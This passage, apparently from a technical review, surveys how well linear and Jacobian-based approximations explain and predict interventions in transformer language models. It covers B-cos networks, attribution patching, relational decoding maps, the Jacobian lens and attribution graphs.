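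AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) designed for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that it can be computed efficiently, in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. The modifications change the local slopes at nonlinear steps, attention and normalisation. Versions of LRP differ in their choice of these slopes, so researchers have long had to choose between decompositions that all sum to the output.

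Token relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can be compared with leave-one-out scores, which are found by deleting a token and rerunning the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about cases where the two differ. Some disagreement is expected for any method that freezes attention, because deleting a token redistributes the attention weights among the remaining tokens.

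### Networks built to compute A(x)x

Instead of choosing a matrix for a finished network, one can design the network so that a particular matrix is meaningful. This is the idea behind *B-cos Networks* (2022). An ordinary linear unit with a weight vector w of length 1 outputs w · x. A B-cos unit multiplies this by a power of the cosine of the angle between w and x:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) (w · x).

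A B-cos unit is linear when B = 1, but with a larger B it responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as w. For an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to w, the cosine is 0.5, so a linear unit outputs 0.5 and a unit with B = 2 outputs 0.25. The unit's output can be written as A(x)x, where A(x) is w scaled by a power of the cosine. A stack of these layers has the same form, and multiplying their scaled weights together gives one matrix for the whole network at that input.

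Training makes the matrix of a B-cos network interpretable, although its reconstruction of the output is no more impressive than any other. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that each unit's output has an upper limit, reached only when the unit's weights align with its input. Training raises the score of the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns in the inputs of that class. A row of the final matrix should then resemble the parts of the image that count as evidence for the corresponding class. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graphs, contrasts this with ReLU networks, whose matrix at an input reproduces the output but doesn't in general align with that input.

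Even here the matrix doesn't give the output's response to a change in the input. In the example with B = 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, the scaled weight along w is 0.5, but nudging the input in the direction of w raises the output at a rate of 0.875, because the angle shrinks as well. B-cos explanations describe contributions to the output and, like Golden's, are linear only at a point.

*B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models into B-cos models. It tests for the same alignment by measuring the cosine between inputs and weights in versions of BERT, using 100 examples from a hate-speech data set. Alignment was generally stronger with B at 1.5 or 2.5 than in the conventional model or with B = 1. With B = 2.5, the best-aligned pairs were more closely aligned than in any other version, but some pairs had very low alignment. Some units then produced strongly negative outputs, which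 the following GELU multiplies by almost zero, so their contributions nearly vanished from the explanation.

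## How well do linear approximations predict interventions inside language models?

A matrix can always be found that reproduces a model's output on one prompt, but it may not correctly predict how the output changes when something inside the model changes. Researchers test this by altering an activation, running the rest of the computation, and comparing the result with the linear prediction.

### Patching one component at a time

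The most common intervention of this kind, activation patching, uses two prompts. Suppose a model predicts "Spain" when given "City: Barcelona, Country:". A researcher runs the model on this prompt again but replaces the activation of one component, such as a neuron, with its activation on a second prompt, "City: Beijing, Country:". If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component matters for the answer.

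Each component requires a separate run, and a neuron counts as a separate component at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involves 2.7 billion neurons counted this way.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt, a′ its activation on the second, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the component, computed on the first prompt. The estimated effect of the patch is

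(a′ − a) · g.

If a neuron's activation would rise from 2 to 5, and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated increase in loss is 0.9. Two ordinary runs and one gradient computation are enough to estimate the effects of all components at once. The formula is gradient times input, with the change in activation in place of the input. The method freezes nothing when computing the gradient, so the estimate is accurate for small enough changes, but swapping activations between two prompts may change them by a large amount.

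Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching's estimates on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted how many runs it took to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, such as patching random sets of components together. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated prompts.

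Estimates can be inaccurate and still rank effects correctly. If every estimate were half the true effect, the ranking would still be perfect. It also helped that Kramár and colleagues used each neuron's value after its activation function, because the loss is closer to linear in that value than in the value before the function is applied.

### Saturation and cancellation

The linear estimate fails badly when an attention head puts almost all its weight on one token. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid of the token's score relative to the others. At a relative score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. The linear estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, which misses 97 percent of the change.

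Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the nonlinear step exactly. They recalculate the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiply the actual change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt in the largest model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components.

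The estimate can also fail when a component has two effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated indirect effect is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient computation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.00, so the neuron no longer drops out of the ranking.

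The repair most improved the estimates for three neurons that the original method had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also depends on the exact prompts, so the repair is less useful when researchers average over many pairs of prompts.

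Even with both repairs, the ranking can miss an important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the low-ranked components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

### One map for a whole relation

Attribution patching computes a new gradient for every prompt. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single affine map could work for all prompts that express the same relation, such as which instrument a musician plays.

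Let s be the intermediate-layer activation at the last token of the name in the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let f(s) be the final activation, which the model decodes as "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues approximated f by Ws + b. They computed the Jacobian J_i of f at eight examples s_i of the relation between musicians and their instruments, then set W to the average of the J_i and b to the average of f(s_i) − J_i s_i.

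They then applied the map to new subjects. The map's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which its top-ranked token matches the model's. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. In 48 percent of the relations, the map agreed with the model for a majority of subjects. It did poorly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive.

A linear regression fitted to eight examples was less faithful than the Jacobian-based map, so the Jacobians contain information that eight input-output pairs don't. The map did much worse when applied to the raw embedding of a subject's name, before the early layers had processed it. Those layers seem to add facts about the subject to its activation, which the map then reads out.

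The average Jacobian, W, underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1. They suggest that normalisation layers cause the underestimate. These layers remove changes in scale, so the Jacobian may give the right direction of change but the wrong size.

A test from October 2026 makes the role of β clearer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write the scaled map as the average over the examples of

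f(s_i) + βJ_i(s − s_i).

With β = 1, the map is an average of ordinary tangent approximations. Its first term is the same for every new subject and tends to dominate, so the map returns much the same answer for all of them. A larger β amplifies the part that depends on the subject. The tangents therefore point in a useful direction but underestimate how much the final activation changes from one subject to another. They approximate that activation poorly over the distance between subjects, even for relations where the rescaled map picks the right token.

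Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to plan interventions. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final activation for Cat Stevens, who does play it, and subtracted the final activation for Miles Davis. They then inverted W to find the change to s that should produce this difference, leaving out the smallest singular values because they would otherwise dominate the inverse. They report that such edits can control the model's output. These edits are better evidence about the model than faithfulness is, because they test how the model responds when s changes.

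### Why some relations are easier

In OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, Rohweder and colleagues found a faithfulness of 87.5 percent for countries and their capitals but only 7.5 percent for people and their fathers. They suspected that the difference depends more on what the subject's activation already contains than on the relation.

To test this, they averaged the model's Jacobians over prompts of the form "France is known for", using other subjects of the same type. They applied the averaged Jacobian to each subject and recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The method isn't given the relation, yet across 28 relations its score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. An affine map seems to work best when the answer is already prominent in the activation.

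The exceptions show a weakness in faithfulness as a measure. The map from a first name to a gender was more faithful than the score predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. For the university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gave that token would be 59 percent faithful. Faithfulness was lower than predicted for fathers and mothers, where nearly every subject has a different answer. All the reported faithfulness figures may also be slightly high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored the map on.

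### Averaging over a thousand prompts

Both kinds of map use prompts chosen for the purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead averages Jacobians over 1,000 varied prompts, and over all pairs of an earlier and a later position in each, to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix and applying the model's unembedding produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens, also assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space.

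Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. They then swapped the activation's components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five in 88 percent of trials, though it had never been in the top ten before.

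In a further test, the researchers found a direction for each concept without the lens, using the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept. They split each direction into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. Swaps along the lens part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, although that part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swaps of the same size along the remainder succeeded in 5 percent.

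The matrices come from unrelated prompts, so the lens could easily have failed these tests. But it only predicts which word will become more likely, not by how much, and a word in the top five counts as a success. It is also less clear how much the Jacobian contributes. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, as if the averaged Jacobian were the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

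### Attribution graphs

A single matrix from an activation to the output doesn't show the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace those steps with an attribution graph, which they build for one prompt at a time:

1. They train a substitute for the model's feedforward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units, or features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token. Many have a recognisable meaning.
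2. They run the original model on the prompt and record where the transcoder's outputs differ from those of the real layers. They add these differences back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes.
3. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

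The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. The only remaining nonlinearity is that each feature stays off until its input passes a threshold.

Like Golden's frozen Jacobian, the frozen model matches the original model exactly on the prompt by construction. Ameisen and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point. This comparison is too favorable to the frozen model, because freezing doesn't preserve the slope.

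Error nodes can account for much of a model's computation. Without the error corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 percent of test prompts. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, about 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error nodes, which the graph can't explain because they have no inputs.

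### Do the graphs predict perturbations?

One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit of the sum, while others estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final 6 and ran the model again. As expected from the graph, the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

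In more systematic comparisons, they also switched off one feature and measured the effect on a later one. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They then made the same perturbations in both the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

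A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. At that angle, rescaling the prediction cannot reduce its squared error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared size of the true change. Most of the error after one layer therefore comes from the direction. Over many layers the errors compound, and the predicted size of the change can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the normalisation factors are frozen, whereas in the original model they would adjust to the perturbation.

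Some of the researchers' choices made the tests in the case studies easier to pass. They usually perturbed features in groups, in whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so these experiments couldn't reveal any effect of a feature on where the model attends.

Such effects can be the most important part of a computation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to features on the option labelled B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model uses that information to determine where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

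### Training for a simple Jacobian

Attribution graphs simplify the interactions between features by freezing parts of the model. Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features whose interactions are simple without freezing anything. They train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input of a feedforward layer and one on its output. Each represents an activation with only k active features.

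The two autoencoders define a function from input features to output features. It decodes the input features into an activation, applies the feedforward layer, and encodes the result. The function's Jacobian shows how strongly each input feature affects each output feature. At most k² entries can be nonzero, since only k input features and k output features are active. With k = 32, that is at most 1,024 entries in a matrix that could have millions or billions. Training optimizes for accurate reconstruction and pushes most of the k² entries towards zero.

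A sparse Jacobian makes it easier to see which features interact at a given input, but those interactions may still be nonlinear. If each output feature were the cube of one input feature, the Jacobian would have at most one nonzero entry in each row, yet it would predict the effects of large changes poorly. An entry can also be zero at one input and large at another. Predicting the effect of switching a feature off would still require knowing how far from the original input the linear approximation stays accurate.

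### Plateaus in activation space

Janiak and colleagues found stable regions, where small changes to an activation barely affect the output. These regions show the saturation problem at the scale of the whole model. Suppose the output follows a sigmoid of 20(t − 0.5) as an activation moves from one prompt at t = 0 to another at t = 1. The tangent at the start predicts a total change of about 0.001, while the true change is almost 1. The tangent at the midpoint has a slope of 5 and predicts an output of 3 at t = 1, about three times the true value.

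Because of these plateaus, a linear approximation can be excellent for every small change but useless for a change large enough to reach another region. This may be one reason attribution patching works as well as it does for single neurons, since patching one neuron usually moves the activation only a short way. Nanda suggested that it would do worse for whole layers, where the changes are larger. Plateaus could also help explain why Hernandez and colleagues had to scale up their Jacobians, since a slope measured inside a plateau is too small to predict the change on the way to another region.

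### Are the layers themselves nearly linear?

Each layer of a transformer may be simpler than the whole model. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's embeddings from the previous layer's. Models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Much of this score comes from the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input. Suppose that a layer adds an unpredictable vector a tenth as long as its input and always at right angles to it. A prediction of no change would still score 0.99, because its squared error would be only 0.01/1.01 of the sum's squared length. The layer's own computation could therefore be entirely nonlinear despite the high score. Razzhigaev and colleagues find that linearity falls when they remove the residual part, and they attribute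 the high score to the layers' small outputs.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also replaced some of the most linear layers with linear maps, or removed them, and neither change significantly affected the model's performance. The replacement result suggests that those layers' nonlinearity matters little, though the layers may contribute little of any kind, since the model also performed about as well when such layers were removed. The test covered only the most linear layers, so the results don't extend to the rest.

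In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) computed the Jacobian of each layer's contribution, excluding the residual connection, in more than 30 language models. They compared the leading singular vectors of these Jacobians between layers and between tokens. If two layers share these directions, the singular vectors of one Jacobian nearly diagonalise the other, so each input direction maps mostly to its matching output direction.

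They found this alignment, which they call coupling, in trained models but not across the layers of untrained ones. Models with stronger coupling did better on benchmarks, and coupling correlated more strongly with the scores than parameter count did. The models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that coupling improves performance.

Coupling is structure shared by Jacobians at different places in a model, so studying a single Jacobian would miss it. It doesn't show how accurate each Jacobian remains as its input changes. Aubry and colleagues also report that a token's embedding follows a straighter path through the layers as training proceeds. This is a different sense of "linear", because a nonlinear function can also move a particular point along a straight line.

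### A nearly linear space inside the network?

Results like these have led some researchers to conjecture that a deep network contains a nearly linear latent space, with early layers encoding the input nonlinearly as features that add together and later layers decoding the sum. This conjecture is stronger than the linear representation hypothesis because it also requires the rest of the network to process a sum of features as a combination of their meanings. Its supporters accept that the overall map from input to output is nonlinear.

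If the conjecture is right, fairly simple linear methods could give researchers much of the control and understanding they want. The successful swaps and edits support the conjecture, as does the editing of diffusion models along fixed directions.

The training behavior of extremely wide networks is a much weaker argument for the conjecture. These networks train almost as if they were linear in their weights, but in the limit where this holds, their hidden units barely change during training. Such a network can't learn new features or transfer them to another task, and the conjecture is about learned features.

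The directions for a concept also change from layer to layer, which is why the Jacobian lens can read earlier layers that the logit lens can't. If there is a linear space, its coordinates therefore change with depth. Critics add that machine-learning researchers are more likely to find linear structure than any other kind because linear algebra is the tool they know best.

Facts that a model gets right but that no affine map found so far recovers are harder to fit into the conjecture. Hernandez and colleagues found such facts in many relations, including the one between companies and their chief executives. They built each map by averaging eight Jacobians, and a better method might still find one that works for some of these facts. In the failures that Rohweder and colleagues studied, there are often hundreds of possible answers, and the map has to pick out the right one from an activation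 that may contain little information about it.
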